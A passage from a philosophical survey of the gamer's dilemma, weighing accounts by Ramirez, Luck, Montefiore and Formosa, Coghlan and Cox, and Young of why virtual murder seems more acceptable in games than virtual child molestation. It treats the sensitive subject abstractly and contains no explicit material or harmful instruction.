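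*Context-realism* is the degree to which the game's world follows the rules that the player believes the real world follows. It is lower if a character survives a fall from a roof, if money pops out of dead bodies, or if the setting is medieval or futuristic. Other characters add a great deal to context-realism when they respond sensibly to what happens to them, while lifelike graphics seem to matter much less.

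To support this, Ramirez compares two experiments. In 2006 Mel Slater and colleagues recreated Stanley Milgram's obedience study in virtual reality. Participants used a physical panel of switches to give electric shocks to a virtual woman, who squirmed, complained and asked them to stop. By Ramirez's account, about two thirds went on to the strongest shocks, and participants showed significant distress. In 2014 Indrajeet Patil and colleagues had participants decide which virtual people would die, for example by dropping a car on one person or on five. The virtual people stood still while the car hung over their heads. Ramirez reports that participants showed none of the distress seen in Slater's study, although the graphics were better.

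This fits Ramirez's account but doesn't establish it. The experiments differed in the task as well as the design, and repeatedly hurting someone who begs you to stop may be more upsetting than making one quick decision. Distress is also different from moral disapproval, since walking along the virtual plank is frightening but nobody thinks it wrong.

Ramirez's other evidence comes from *Grand Theft Auto V*. Players show little concern about killing pedestrians, and Ramirez thinks the design explains why. The camera floats behind the character, information covers the screen, the pedestrians behave like robots, and a character who "dies" soon reappears outside a hospital. But many players were disturbed by the mission "By the Book", in which they have to torture a man for information. The camera moves in close, the usual displays disappear, and the player follows the victim's condition by listening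 to a heart monitor. The player also moves the control stick to imitate using the torture instruments, while the victim screams and pleads.

This is a better comparison than the two experiments, because the same players react differently within one game. But the act and the design both change. People may find virtual torture worse than virtual killing however a game presents it, which would be a puzzle like Luck's. A clearer test would present the same torture with the ordinary camera and robotic victims.

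Ramirez then explains the dilemma much as Ali did. Designers of murder games want them to be fun, so they include health displays, quick recoveries and loot. Games about child molestation, where they exist, are mostly pornography, and their designers want players to respond as they would to the real thing. Ramirez cites one that is set in an ordinary home and seen through the character's eyes. People therefore compare unrealistic murders with realistic molestation. Ali's imagined *God of War* scene has a mythical setting and happens off-screen, so Ramirez is not surprised that it seems less objectionable.

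People's judgments might also depend on whether an act is presented as *personal* or *impersonal*, a distinction the psychologist Joshua Greene draws between moral dilemmas. Pushing someone in front of a train with your own hands is personal, while pulling a switch that sends the train towards them is impersonal, and people tend to judge the push more harshly. Ramirez observes that players mostly kill with guns, from a distance, while molestation is nearly always personal. A fair comparison would have to account for this too, perhaps by comparing molestation with strangling.

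Explaining people's judgements by their experiences is difficult because most people who condemn virtual molestation have never played a game that contains it. They condemn it after hearing a description, so the judgement cannot come from how playing felt to them. Ramirez could say that they are imagining how it would feel. The explanation would then be about what people imagine, like Ali's, and we could test it by describing a crude, unrealistic game and asking whether they still object.

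In a note, Ramirez says that rescuing the dilemma would take evidence that people's intuitions still conflict when features such as perspectival fidelity and context-realism are the same for both acts.

### The general dilemma and the narrow one

Montefiore and Formosa designed an imaginary game with this property, but they first separated two versions of Luck's problem. Their *general dilemma* consists of three claims:

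- **G1.** Players have a justified moral intuition that virtual murder is permissible in all cases.
- **G2.** Players have a justified moral intuition that virtual child molestation is impermissible in all cases.
- **G3.** Players cannot defend a morally relevant difference between the acts that would make the first permissible and the second impermissible.

Rejecting G3 resolves the dilemma, and rejecting G1 or G2 dissolves it. The *narrow dilemma* replaces "all cases" with "some cases":

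- **N1.** Players have a justified moral intuition that virtual murder is permissible in some cases.
- **N2.** Players have a justified moral intuition that virtual child molestation is impermissible in those same cases.
- **N3.** Players cannot defend a morally relevant difference between the acts in those cases.

The change makes the dilemma much harder to dissolve. A single exception refutes G1 or G2. Luck later described an official who performs virtual molestation only because his job is to classify new games, and who seems to do nothing wrong. To dissolve the narrow dilemma, someone must show that there is no case in which virtual murder seems permissible, virtual molestation seems impermissible, and both intuitions are justified. Ali and Ramirez would need their accounts to cover every game.

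Montefiore and Formosa accept that presentation matters, and they illustrate this with an imaginary "Medieval Game". The player is a prince who has to choose between two acts against the same young princess. One counts as child molestation by modern standards. The player selects it from a menu, sees nothing of it, and prevents a war. The other is murder, which the player carries out step by step in a long and graphic scene, starting a war. They expect many people to find the murder worse. They then reverse the presentation and the consequences, and expect the usual judgement to return.

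The game is a good counterexample to the general dilemma, but it changes several things at once. Someone might prefer the first option because it saves thousands of virtual lives, not because it happens off-screen. Montefiore and Formosa also note that people might react differently if the child were much younger, in which case presentation and consequences would not fully explain their reactions.

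### A game with ten levels

Their other imaginary game, *How Low Will You Go?*, changes the presentation gradually and keeps it as similar as possible for both acts. The player chooses murder mode or molestation mode. At level 1, each is a simple story told from outside the character, with blocky graphics, eight-bit music and almost no choices. With each new level, both modes become more realistic and give the player more control. By level 10, the player sees through the character's eyes, can do almost anything, and has an experience much like performing the act.

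Montefiore and Formosa compare playing level 1 to reading a novel. If it is permissible to read *The Godfather*, which is full of murder, and *Lolita*, which is narrated by a child molester, it should be permissible to play either mode. Near the top, murder mode has become a murder and torture simulator that feels almost real, and they expect players to object to both modes. But they think that players would object to molestation mode sooner. Their rough suggestion for where the judgements change looks like this:

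| Levels | Murder mode seems | Molestation mode seems |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | permissible | permissible |
| 4 to 6 | permissible | impermissible |
| 7 to 10 | impermissible | impermissible |

The narrow dilemma exists at any level where murder mode seems permissible and molestation mode does not. There is at least one such level if players start to object to molestation mode at an earlier level than to murder mode, whatever the exact numbers.

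Ali's account doesn't remove the dilemma. At level 5, both modes have the same mixture of story and freedom, so the comparison isn't between a murder story and a molestation simulator. Ramirez's account has the same problem, since both modes have equal perspectival fidelity and context-realism, and perhaps neither is realistic enough at level 5 to give a virtually real experience. These accounts work best at the extremes, where the two judgements already agree.

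Montefiore and Formosa also try their repaired version of the argument from pornography. They think molestation mode would probably become child pornography only at the higher levels, where the images are realistic. But murder mode at those levels would resemble a film of a real killing, and people would object to that too. At the middle levels, anything erotic would come mostly from the writing or from very abstract pictures. Like most readers of *Lolita*, a player could follow such a story without wanting to do what it describes, but many people might still think it wrong to play.

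The middle levels are also a problem for the constant discount that Davnall identified. On the invented scale, murder scores 100 and molestation 80. If the discount is large at level 1 and shrinks with each level, but is always the same for both modes, then murder mode has the higher score at every level and should become impermissible first. Montefiore and Formosa expect the opposite. Either people think that real molestation is worse than real murder, or something besides the badness of the real act is affecting their judgement.

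Ramirez could reply that the two modes may not produce the same experience, even though they have the same design. Players have killed thousands of virtual people and are used to treating it as part of a game, while hardly any of them have performed virtual molestation. The same camera and controls might therefore make molestation feel real at level 4 and murder only at level 7. This would preserve the idea that people object to what feels real. But Ramirez's own test requires evidence with the design held constant, and the reply also makes the judgement depend on what players are used to. Someone who had played hundreds of molestation games might find level 6 innocent, but few people would take that as evidence that level 6 was innocent.

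It may also be impossible to make the two modes equally realistic. Firing a gun takes one press of a button in a game and one pull of a trigger in life, but molestation has no comparable match, so it is hard to say what "level 5" means for both. This is less of a problem for the text game, which can report either act in one flat sentence and so present both in the same way.

Nobody has built the ten-level game, and the table records what the philosophers Montefiore and Formosa expect people to think. They say their narrow dilemma needs empirical support, and later surveys have begun to examine how control and realism affect people's judgements. Montefiore and Formosa suspect that the difference at the middle levels comes from gaming conventions and taste, so they doubt that the intuitions there are morally justified.

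### What designers are responsible for

Designers decide nearly everything that Ali and Ramirez consider important, including the story, the choices, the camera and how a victim behaves. Ramirez defends the *Equivalence Principle*, which seems to apply more to designers than to players. According to this principle, if it would be wrong to put a person through an experience, it would also be wrong to put them through a virtually real version of it. The more likely a simulation is to feel real, the better the reasons for making it must be.

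The rule is most convincing when the player has no warning. Someone who buys a crime game and then has to torture a man to continue can fairly complain about the designers. A player who seeks out a realistic torture game has less to complain about, and it is odd to say they have wronged themselves by playing it.

Makers and players also need different defences. A player can say that a virtual act has no real victim, but making and selling a game is a real act with real customers. A studio could believe that a curious player like Cora does nothing wrong in molestation mode and still refuse to make it because, like the shop, it cannot tell Cora from Greg. It could consistently sell murder mode, without finding any moral difference between the two virtual acts, if it had reason to expect less harm from that mode's buyers.

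Montefiore and Formosa (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet the Gamer's Dilemma*, argue that philosophers have concentrated on extreme content such as virtual murder and molestation, and should also examine the systems that games use. They connect these systems with research on *dark patterns*, designs that trick or pressure people into choices they would not otherwise make. For example, a game might sell random prizes for real money or take away a player's progress if they miss a day.

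They also distinguish *intravirtual* effects, which occur inside the game world, from *extravirtual* effects, which occur outside it. Robbing a virtual shop causes a loss only within the game, but a countdown clock that pushes a player into buying a virtual sword costs that player real money. Someone can object to the clock without relying on an intuition about victimless acts, because the player is the victim. A farming game that uses such methods on children could do more harm than *Grand Theft Auto*, even if nobody in it commits a virtual crime.

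## The gravity of the wrong, from 2022

Montefiore and Formosa expect people to object only to molestation mode at the middle levels of their imaginary game, even though the two modes are equally realistic there. If they are right, the reason may lie in the acts themselves. Luck rejected five differences between the acts in 2009, but in *The Grave Resolution to the Gamer's Dilemma* (2022) he proposed one of his own. He argued that molestation, unlike murder in most cases, is too grave a wrong to treat lightly.

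### Treating a wrong lightly

One can set out the argument in four steps:

1. A person who plays at a wrong for entertainment treats it lightly.
2. Some wrongs are so grave that nobody should treat them lightly.
3. Child molestation is one of these wrongs, but murder usually is not.
4. So virtual molestation is wrong, while virtual murder can be permissible.

A wrong is "fair-game" if people may treat it lightly and "off-limits" if they may not. Montefiore and Formosa (2023), in *Crossing the Fictional Line*, report that Luck recognises two ways of treating a wrong lightly. The player's attitude may be playful, or the game may handle the wrong in poor taste, as a crude joke about the Holocaust does. Film critics and professional gamers can watch or play the same things as everyone else without being playful.

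Luck also looks beyond video games. Coghlan and Cox (2023), in *Between death and suffering*, repeat his question of why audiences happily watch *Midsomer Murders*, a British detective series, but would not watch "Midsomer Molestations". Many people also enjoy murder mystery parties, where guests play suspects in an invented killing, but would avoid a party themed around child molestation, although nobody would get hurt at either.

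Television also somewhat supports the idea that lightness matters. *Law & Order: Special Victims Unit* has had more than 25 seasons about detectives who investigate sex crimes, many of them against children, so audiences accept molestation as a subject for entertainment. But that series is mostly solemn, while *Midsomer Murders* treats murder in a cosy and often funny way. People may object more to a cheerful treatment of molestation than to the subject itself.

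The argument depends on what makes a wrong grave. Luck describes graveness as "something like seriousness or solemnity" and considers it an objective property. According to Montefiore and Formosa, he thinks it depends partly on the act itself and partly on the circumstances, such as who committed the wrong and how long ago. A joke about a disaster can come "too soon", and a story can be "too close" to real events. A wrong can also be graver when one group misrepresents another and has long benefited from doing so, as white people have with black people.

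Oppression, which Luck understands as the long-term, systematic denial of justice, is the most important factor separating molestation from murder. He argues that rape, molestation and homophobic insults are instances of oppression and that murder typically is not. But a lynching is both a murder and an instance of oppression, so a light-hearted game about lynching would be off-limits. This fits Luck's earlier remark about murder games that single out a group.

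### Whether molestation is graver than murder

Most people think murder is at least as serious as molestation. Luck relied on something like this view in 2009, when he rejected the answer about singling out children. Montefiore and Formosa point out that the criminal law typically does not punish sexual violence more severely than murder. They admit that sentences are an imperfect guide, because sentencing also reflects factors such as deterrence and the offender's remorse.

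Montefiore and Formosa also turn to the philosophical literature on evil, which tries to explain what makes some wrongs so much worse than others. Philosophers consider how badly an act damages the victim's life, whether the perpetrator acted from sadism, and whether other people can comprehend why someone would do it. By these standards, torturing people or chopping off their limbs for pleasure is about as grave as a wrong can be, yet many players accept both in games. Montefiore and Formosa compare these acts with a character's repeated but mild mockery of a disabled child to impress friends. They expect many people to find the mockery off-limits in a game, although no plausible theory of evil would make it much graver than sadistic torture.

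Luck could reply that being grave is different from being bad. A funeral is grave, but there is nothing wrong with it. Mocking a disabled child belongs to a long history of contempt for disabled people, so it might be graver than torture in his sense, even though torture is much worse.

This reply would save the third step but weaken the second. The claim that nobody should make light of a grave wrong probably sounds obvious because "grave" suggests "terrible". If it means something closer to "connected with oppression", Luck has to explain why people may play at torture but not at a lesser wrong that has this connection. One possible reason is that oppression continues partly because people don't take it seriously, so every joke helps it a little. That is plausible, but it turns the argument into a claim about the effects of games, which needs the same evidence that Montefiore and Formosa's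 repaired argument from pornography lacks.

Oppression also fits the cases imperfectly. Hardly anyone thinks it off-limits to conquer other peoples and take their cities in the *Civilization* strategy games, although conquest has led to some of the longest denials of justice in history. It is also unclear whether child molestation is an instance of oppression, since Patridge, for one, does not think society oppresses children as a class. And if playing at molestation is wrong because of oppression, it should be less wrong in a society where abuse is rare and the courts always believe the victims, but few people would expect their objection to weaken there.

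Montefiore and Formosa have a different complaint about "too soon" and "too close". Jesus and Muhammad lived many centuries ago, but mocking them still upsets many people. An accurate depiction of a homeless man's humiliation last week might upset nobody, if nobody cared about him. Montefiore and Formosa conclude that nearness matters only because people tend to care more about what is near. They accept that deeply upsetting people is a reason not to do something, though a good political point, for example, might outweigh it. But this doesn't help with the dilemma, because we already know that people are more upset by virtual molestation than by virtual murder and want to know whether they are right to be.

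### The same puzzle in novels and films

Even if Luck's answer fails, his examples may show that the problem is broader than philosophers had thought. He treats the gamer's dilemma as one case of a *paradox of treating wrongdoing lightly*, which also arises for films, television and jokes. Ali's "representation dilemma", from the same year, covers some of the same ground. If Luck is right, several earlier answers are incomplete. Someone who watches "Midsomer Molestations" doesn't control or choose what happens, so the objection to it can't be explained by the player's freedom, which Ali appealed to in 2015, or by the choice to simulate a wrong, which Tillson appealed to.

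Montefiore and Formosa doubt that the dilemma depends on the player pressing the button. They cite a 2021 study by Polito and Hitchens, which found that people using interactive media felt more present in the fictional world, and more involved with the character, than people watching films or television or reading books. That could make a virtual crime feel more like the player's own act, and Montefiore and Formosa agree that this may matter morally in some cases. But they also imagine an offensive game with terrible graphics, a view from high above and a story that keeps the player at a distance. Even if players hardly felt present in such a game, people might still accept murder in it and reject molestation.

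Feeling involved in a virtual crime may also be innocent. Montefiore and Formosa borrow a distinction from Mildenberger, who wrote in 2017 about killing in multiplayer games. A player might run over a pedestrian because the character would want to, because it helps to win the game, or to upset a friend who is watching and has asked them not to. Mildenberger thought that only the player who sets out to upset someone could be doing wrong, and that the wrong has nothing to do with the killing.

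The Australian guidelines of 2012 refuse classification to a computer game that merely contains "descriptions or depictions of child sexual abuse", but they refuse a game for its violence only if the violence has a very high impact and is also excessively frequent, prolonged, detailed or repetitive. According to Montefiore and Formosa, similar standards apply to other media. These rules are decent evidence that people make the distinction well beyond games, though they cannot show that it is justified.

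The medium still makes some difference. Books do not go through the same kind of classification. Vladimir Nabokov published *Lolita* in 1955, and when Stanley Kubrick filmed it in 1962, censors made the narrator's relationship with the girl less erotic. Shakespeare's *Titus Andronicus* includes a sexual assault but, as Ramirez observed, causes far less controversy than games do. Perhaps a written description is less confronting than a picture. Montefiore, Formosa and Polito later surveyed participants on the comparison between media in *Extending the Gamer's Dilemma* (2024).

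### Whether lightness matters

Montefiore and Formosa accept the wider puzzle but think Luck was wrong to describe it in terms of lightness. Many people play *The Last of Us* or *The Walking Dead* with the attention they would give a demanding film. More importantly, a designer could make a game for paedophiles that had molestation as its central subject and treated it seriously. Such a game would not trivialise molestation, and its seriousness might well make the game worse.

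Cora and Greg illustrate the problem. Cora was only curious and treated the act fairly lightly, while Greg may have been entirely serious. If lightness were the fault, Cora would be the one to criticise. Luck could say that using molestation as entertainment is light treatment however absorbed the player is. But by that standard, players of *The Last of Us* also treat its killings lightly, and the word becomes much less informative.

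Light treatment can also be good. Montefiore and Formosa give the example of Ernst Lubitsch's *To Be or Not to Be* (1942), a comedy that makes the Nazis look ridiculous. This example is less convincing, because one can laugh at the Nazis without laughing at what they did to their victims.

Montefiore and Formosa therefore rename the puzzle the *Paradox of Fictionally Going Too Far*. People accept many more depictions of murder than of sexual violence, across many media and in both light and serious treatments, and nobody has found a moral difference that justifies this. Tone can still matter in the new version. A solemn police drama about molestation can be acceptable while a cosy one goes too far, but murder would be acceptable in both.

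Widening the puzzle also allows a comparison with how philosophers discuss other fiction. Those who write about horror films usually ask why people enjoy things they would hate to see in real life. Others ask whether it is rational to feel sorry for a character who never existed. According to Montefiore and Formosa, philosophers in both debates commonly assume that the audience does nothing immoral, while those who write about games commonly assume that a player who goes too far does something wrong. Montefiore and Formosa think the writers on games are more likely to be mistaken. The comparison does show an inconsistency, but the writers on horror might be the ones who have overlooked a moral question.

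### Professional players

*From the Gamer's Dilemma to the Real World* (Ekdahl, 2023) responded to *Crossing the Fictional Line* with a commentary about e-sports, in which people compete at video games, often professionally. Ekdahl accepted the wider puzzle and agreed that its explanation need not be moral. E-sports interested him because they combine extremely violent games with a serious attitude.

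Montefiore and Formosa's reply, *Can E‑Sport Gamers Permissibly Engage with Off‑Limits Virtual Wrongdoings?* (2023), distinguishes two kinds of immersion. A player can be immersed in a game's content (its story and what its images represent) or in its systems (the rules and techniques that decide who wins). A professional *Counter-Strike* player may see a well-timed shot where a spectator sees a man being killed. Such a player might experience any virtual wrong as having no moral significance.

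Montefiore and Formosa speculate that ordinary players have learned to see killing in this way because it is so common in games. Sexual violence is rare in games, so players cannot help noticing what it represents. Ulbricht had given much the same explanation. Montefiore and Formosa suggest that this habit might even justify people's acceptance of virtual murder, though they leave open whether it makes the act innocent or is itself a cause for concern.

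The habit doesn't seem to justify anything by itself. If there were a professional league for Luck's version of *Counter-Strike*, in which teams can score points through virtual molestation, its players might no longer notice what they were doing after ten years. Most people would probably find that more disturbing and wouldn't conclude that the league had become acceptable.

The league is also a problem for Luck's account. If professionals don't play playfully, the attitude of the players in this league doesn't treat molestation lightly. Luck would have to object that the game is in poor taste and blame the players for taking part. That complaint is reasonable, but it seems to be mainly about the game's designers.

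### Death, suffering and self-repugnance

Coghlan and Cox try to explain why some wrongs are harder to play at than others by asking what a player ought to feel. They begin with remorse, which is *fitting*, or appropriate, when a driver who is texting hits something and believes it was a pedestrian. If the driver discovers that it was a roll of carpet, guilt about texting may still be fitting, but remorse for hurting someone is not. Remorse is likewise never a fitting response to virtual murder, since nobody died.

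Coghlan and Cox think disgust is different. A fictional scene of a cruel experiment on a dog can be disgusting even though the viewer knows it is invented, and the viewer is right to find the experimenters morally repugnant. If someone else turned out to be controlling the experimenters, the viewer should find that person repugnant instead. In a game, the player is the person in control. Coghlan and Cox call the player's fitting response *self-repugnance*, which means finding oneself repulsive and is stronger than disapproving of oneself. They argue that, other things being equal, it is wrong to play a game in a way that makes profound self-repugnance fitting, even if the player does not feel it.

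Coghlan and Cox then have to show that self-repugnance is fitting for virtual molestation but not for virtual murder. Murder may be the greatest harm one person can do to another, but the harm is the loss of everything the rest of the victim's life would have contained, and the dead do not experience that loss. Epicurus and his followers inferred that death does not harm the dead at all. Coghlan and Cox do not need to go that far. They claim only that nobody can imagine what this loss is like for the dead, because it isn't like anything. When people try, they think of the grieving family or a lonely last hour. Coghlan and Cox suggest that this is one reason people tell ghost stories, which give the dead something to experience.

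Molestation, by contrast, generally causes profound suffering that can last for many years and that people can vividly imagine. A character who dies in a game stops suffering, but the player can picture a molested character's future. So Coghlan and Cox conclude that treating virtual molestation lightly involves a failure of feeling, while treating virtual murder lightly need not.

This improves on Luck's account in one respect. Coghlan and Cox suggest that a wrong is very grave when a strong emotional response to the violation and suffering is fitting. Murder can then be worse than molestation and still less grave in this sense, without any appeal to oppression. They also use the idea to explain the ten-level game. If people are more sensitive to fictional suffering than to fictional death, they will object to molestation mode at a less realistic level.

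Coghlan and Cox find further support in "By the Book", the *Grand Theft Auto V* mission that Ramirez discussed. While one character, Trevor, tortures a man for information, the player also controls Michael, who is watching a party through the scope of a sniper rifle. The player has to guess which guest fits a vague description of a terrorist and shoot, probably aware that the guest may be innocent. Coghlan and Cox consider the shooting about as realistic as the torture, but it did not attract the same moral criticism. Ramirez's account therefore seems to leave something out.

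The two halves of the mission are a closer match than torture and an ordinary killing on the street. But Michael fires one shot at a distant stranger, while Trevor repeatedly hurts a man in front of him, so Greene's distinction between personal and impersonal harm would also predict that people mind the torture more. Separating the two explanations would require a version of the mission in which Michael strangles the guest.

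### Whether self-repugnance shows that the player did wrong

The contrast between death and suffering gives odd results when the victim of an attack survives. Suppose one player deliberately runs over a pedestrian and kills her, while another does the same but only maims her. Only the maimed pedestrian goes on suffering, so the second player should apparently feel more self-repugnance, and could improve matters by running her over again to kill her. Hardly anyone judges *Grand Theft Auto* players this way.

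Coghlan and Cox could answer that running someone over is not a violation. But they define a violation as an assault on a person's bodily or psychological integrity that is apt to cause significant long-term suffering and moral injury, and deliberately maiming someone seems to qualify. They could also answer that suffering has to be vividly portrayed, but the text game's one flat sentence portrays no suffering. If the player is supposed to imagine the child's later life, a player who murders a stranger could also imagine the stranger's children growing up without a parent.

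Even so, people may react as they do because suffering is easier to imagine than death. Hemmingsen separates explaining where an intuition comes from, which belongs to psychology and the social sciences, from justifying it. Coghlan and Cox want to do both, since they call the difference in feeling a rational response to the two wrongs. But the limits of our imagination are a strange basis for a moral distinction, because being unable to imagine other people's suffering would not entitle someone to play at causing it.

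An emotion can also be a fitting response to a fiction without showing that anyone has acted wrongly. Fear is a fitting response to the shark in a film, but the viewer is not in danger. Disgust could likewise fit what a game depicts without the player having done anything disgusting. Coghlan and Cox get from the depiction to the player by claiming that, special circumstances aside, it is repugnant to have your character do something repugnant. Yet Nabokov had the narrator of *Lolita* molest a child, and most readers do not find Nabokov repulsive for it. Coghlan and Cox would excuse someone who directed a repugnant act because they had no choice or faced a tragic one. They doubt that a player could use this excuse, since a player can always switch the game off, but Nabokov could also have stopped writing.

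Perhaps Nabokov's serious purpose excuses him. If so, purposes matter, and an official who plays the game to classify it also has an excuse. Cora's curiosity might be a weaker excuse. Greg would have none, but we could already criticise him for his motive.

The same claim limits the account's scope. A viewer of "Midsomer Molestations" directs nobody, so self-repugnance of this kind does not explain what would be wrong with watching it. Coghlan and Cox could say that enjoying the programme is repugnant in some other way, but they would need a separate argument for that.

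Montefiore and Luck (2024), in *The repugnant resolution*, also conclude that Coghlan and Cox have not resolved the dilemma. They agree on this even though Luck thinks the simplest explanation of the intuitions is that they have a moral basis, while Montefiore, in his work with Formosa, suspects that they do not.

Coghlan (2025), in *Integrity and the Gamer's Dilemma*, has since connected self-repugnance with the player's own commitments. He imagines a game called *Scourge of Students*, which encourages the player to treat a simulated class with disdain and neglect. A committed teacher might feel self-repugnance because playing it would betray something central to their life. Someone in another profession might just find it funny. Coghlan thinks words such as "integrity" describe this better than "permissible" and "impermissible" do.

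The example is convincing about the teacher, but it makes the original question harder to answer. Almost everyone objects to virtual molestation, including people whose lives have little to do with children, so the objection cannot depend on a special commitment like the teacher's. Coghlan says that integrity also depends on whether a person's commitments are morally worthy, so a player cannot escape criticism by not caring about children. But a player who does care about them, and who sees the virtual child as only a line of text, may not be betraying that commitment.

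## Convention, taste and shared disapproval as explanations

Luck, Coghlan and Cox each looked for one feature of child molestation that makes it wrong to simulate in a game. Young (2016), in *A New Approach to Resolving the Gamer's Dilemma*, had already called the search for a single difference "futile", because people object to virtual molestation for many reasons. Young argues that their shared disapproval is enough to make the act wrong. Montefiore and Formosa also think that shared attitudes explain why virtual murder and virtual molestation seem so different, but doubt that the difference is moral.

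### Disapproval and the reasons for it

Young's theory is a form of *expressivism*, an account of what people are doing when they call something wrong. *Moral realists* think "murder is wrong" can be true in much the same way as "Everest is the highest mountain in the world", whose truth doesn't depend on how anyone feels about mountains. Expressivists think a person who says "murder is wrong" is expressing an attitude, much as people do when they boo.

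*A meta-ethical approach to single-player gamespace* (Young, 2014) discusses a well-known problem for this view. A person can accept the sentence "If murder is wrong, then it is wrong to persuade a friend to murder" without disapproving of murder, because it only concerns what follows *if* murder is wrong. The meaning of "wrong" must therefore involve more than disapproval. Michael Ridge proposed in 2006 that a moral judgement combines an attitude with a belief. On his account, the speaker disapproves of some property, such as causing suffering, and believes that the act has it. The belief can be true or false, so people can reason with it.

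People can disapprove of the same act for different reasons. Suppose two players both call virtual molestation wrong, one because they believe it leads to harm and the other because they believe it invites players to delight in something immoral. Young would say that they share a *de re* attitude, which is their disapproval of the act itself, but have different *de dicto* attitudes, which are their reasons for disapproving.

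Young thinks that once enough people in a society disapprove of an act, their disapproval becomes a moral norm, even if they never agree on a reason. He follows the philosopher Jesse Prinz, who holds that the things people construct are real once they exist. A banknote has value only because people accept it, yet someone can still be mistaken about what it is worth. Similarly, a person whose attitude departs from the norm has the wrong attitude by their society's standard, and others may rebuke them for it. The theory's full name is *constructive ecumenical expressivism*, "constructive" because people build the norm and "ecumenical" because it makes room for beliefs as well as attitudes.

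In 2014 Young used the theory to explain why people had not agreed about virtual acts. Almost everyone condemns real murder and molestation, but a virtual act is a different act and may lack the properties people object to. Young found no established norm about virtual murder or molestation, and concluded that nobody was yet warranted in calling them wrong. Young argued that decisions about banning content should instead depend on how well players cope with it psychologically. In 2015 Young asked how people could reach a moral consensus when they interpret the same game differently. By 2016 Young thought it uncontroversial that players, and Western society generally, object more to virtual molestation than to virtual murder, and used the theory to explain why.

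### How a norm could separate the two acts

According to Young, people disapprove more of virtual molestation than of virtual murder because they collectively believe there are more reasons against it. Some think it appeals to players who like the idea of the real act. Others think it endangers children or women, or that it is wrong to pick victims because they are children. Fewer people believe such things about virtual murder. Young criticised all of these reasons earlier in the same book, but a false belief can support an attitude as well as a true one. Beliefs about virtual acts are also hard to refute because the acts are so open to interpretation.

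In 2024 Young applied the theory to more of the proposed answers. Bartel disapproves of making inequality erotic, Coghlan and Cox of acts that make self-repugnance fitting, and Luck of making light of grave wrongs. They all believe virtual molestation does what they disapprove of, so on Young's account they support the same norm, although their theories compete. Young assumes there are no objective moral properties, so Luck must be wrong to think graveness is one, but his reason still counts.

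A reason counts only if it is internally consistent, no evidence has refuted it, and the person who holds it is willing to revise it. Young gives the example of people who object to virtual molestation only because the real act would take place outside marriage, but who accept child marriage. Their reason fails because it is not an objection to child abuse.

Young expected critics to say that this is just the appeal to social acceptance again, which Luck had rejected in 2009 and Young had too. Young replies that a norm based on many reasons survives the loss of a few, unlike a convention based on an unexplained feeling, which can change on a whim. If a society condemned murder only because it broke God's law, a loss of faith might undo the norm, but actual societies have plenty of other reasons to condemn it.

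Young also considers a society that looks down on people with darker skin. One can keep asking its members why they do so until they rely on a belief that is demonstrably false. Young admits that this will happen only "ideally", since some beliefs, such as those based on a sacred text, may be impossible to prove true or false.

### Luck's verdict and the problem of relativism

Luck (2018), in *Can Young's constructive ecumenical expressivism resolve the gamer's dilemma?*, concluded that the theory can resolve the dilemma. If a norm condemns virtual molestation and no norm condemns virtual murder, the acts differ morally under the theory, and the third claim of the dilemma is false. But he thought the theory had "limited appeal". For example, anyone who accepts it has to accept that slavery is permissible in a society that does not disapprove of it enough, and many people would probably rather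 leave the dilemma unsolved than do so.

Young accepted this consequence in 2024 but tried to limit it by distinguishing local claims, which concern one society's norm alone, from global claims, which compare the norms of different societies. Suppose society A condemns an act that society B permits, and B's norm rests on a wider range of reasons that have survived criticism. On Young's view, A's condemnation is justified within A, but B's norm is superior, and the people of A should revise theirs once they know about B's. So a norm that permits slavery could be justified within its own society and still be inferior to another society's norm.

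The comparison depends on the number and variety of reasons, which is a poor guide. Suppose the members of one society defend slavery for five reasons, drawn from sources such as scripture, economics and tradition, while everyone in another condemns it for the same reason, that nobody may own another person. The defenders have more reasons. Young could answer that some of the five rest on false beliefs about the enslaved, and that criticism would remove them. But two or three might remain, and they would still outnumber the one. Young cannot reply that only the one reason is true, because on this theory no moral claim describes a fact.

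In 2024 Young also allowed the bare intuition "it's just wrong" to count as a reason. This intuition easily meets the conditions because it has so little content that evidence could hardly refute it. But people troubled by the dilemma want support for their intuition about virtual molestation, and Young's account makes that intuition part of its own support.

Cora, the curious player of the text game, raises another difficulty for Young's view. Suppose she believes that choosing the flat sentence had none of the properties she disapproves of. Young imagines being such a player and concludes that if most people disagree, the player should change their attitude. Yet Young also requires consistency only between a person's attitude and their own beliefs. Cora would have to disapprove of an act without believing anything bad about it. She could instead try to persuade other people to change their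 beliefs. If she succeeded, the norm would change, and Young accepts that it could come to permit virtual molestation. Until then, on Young's view, she has the wrong attitude even if every reason behind the norm is mistaken.

### A convention inherited from shooting games

Montefiore and Formosa look for the origin of the two intuitions in the history of games. Players shot aliens in *Space Invaders* (1978), rocks and flying saucers in *Asteroids* (1979), demons in *Doom* (1993) and criminals in *Max Payne* (2001). The targets in such games are usually enemies, so the killing is justified within the story. Montefiore and Formosa think players came to treat killing as an ordinary part of games, and that this acceptance could "bleed into" cases where the killing is not justified.

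Montefiore and Formosa give the example of running over three characters in *Grand Theft Auto V*: a criminal, a possible criminal and an innocent pedestrian. Only the last killing is clearly murder, but they doubt that it feels very different to the player. Computer-controlled characters also tend to fight back and sometimes attack first, so players can often claim self-defence.

Unlike killing, which can be justified in self-defence, sexual violence has no justified form from which acceptance could spread. Montefiore and Formosa conclude that players have inherited a convention that permits killing but none that permits sexual violence. This could explain why only molestation seems wrong at the middle levels of their ten-level game, which present both acts in the same way.

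Montefiore and Formosa give two reasons to favour this explanation. First, it would account for why philosophers have struggled to find a moral difference, since there might not be one. Second, several of the proposed differences depend on detailed facts about how games affect players or society. Nobody has established these facts, and they think it unlikely that people's intuitions reliably follow them. They admit that neither reason proves that the intuitions have no moral basis.

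This explanation depends heavily on how one groups the acts. Montefiore and Formosa group murder with killings, some of which are justified, and molestation with sexual assaults, none of which are. But they could also have grouped molestation with sexual acts, most of which are innocent. Some games include consensual sex, so acceptance might have spread from sex to sexual assault as it did from killing to murder, but it has not. They could reply that sex is much rarer in games than killing, or that a justified killing and a murder often look the same on screen and take the same button press, whereas the absence of consent is hard to overlook. Both replies are reasonable, but the first explains the difference mainly by familiarity, and the second suggests that players are responding to something morally important.

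### Poor taste, discomfort and blame

If virtual molestation is not wrong, Montefiore and Formosa need another explanation of why people object to it. They suggest that engaging in it may be in poor taste, make people uncomfortable, or conflict with a non-moral ideal of the person they want to be. They point out that many people would be unwilling to eat insects, go skydiving or write ungrammatical sentences, even though they do not think any of these things are immoral.

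Discomfort explains why a person would not play a game that involves virtual molestation, but not why they would condemn someone else for playing it. People who would never skydive seldom think badly of those who do, but most people who object to virtual molestation do not want anyone to choose it.

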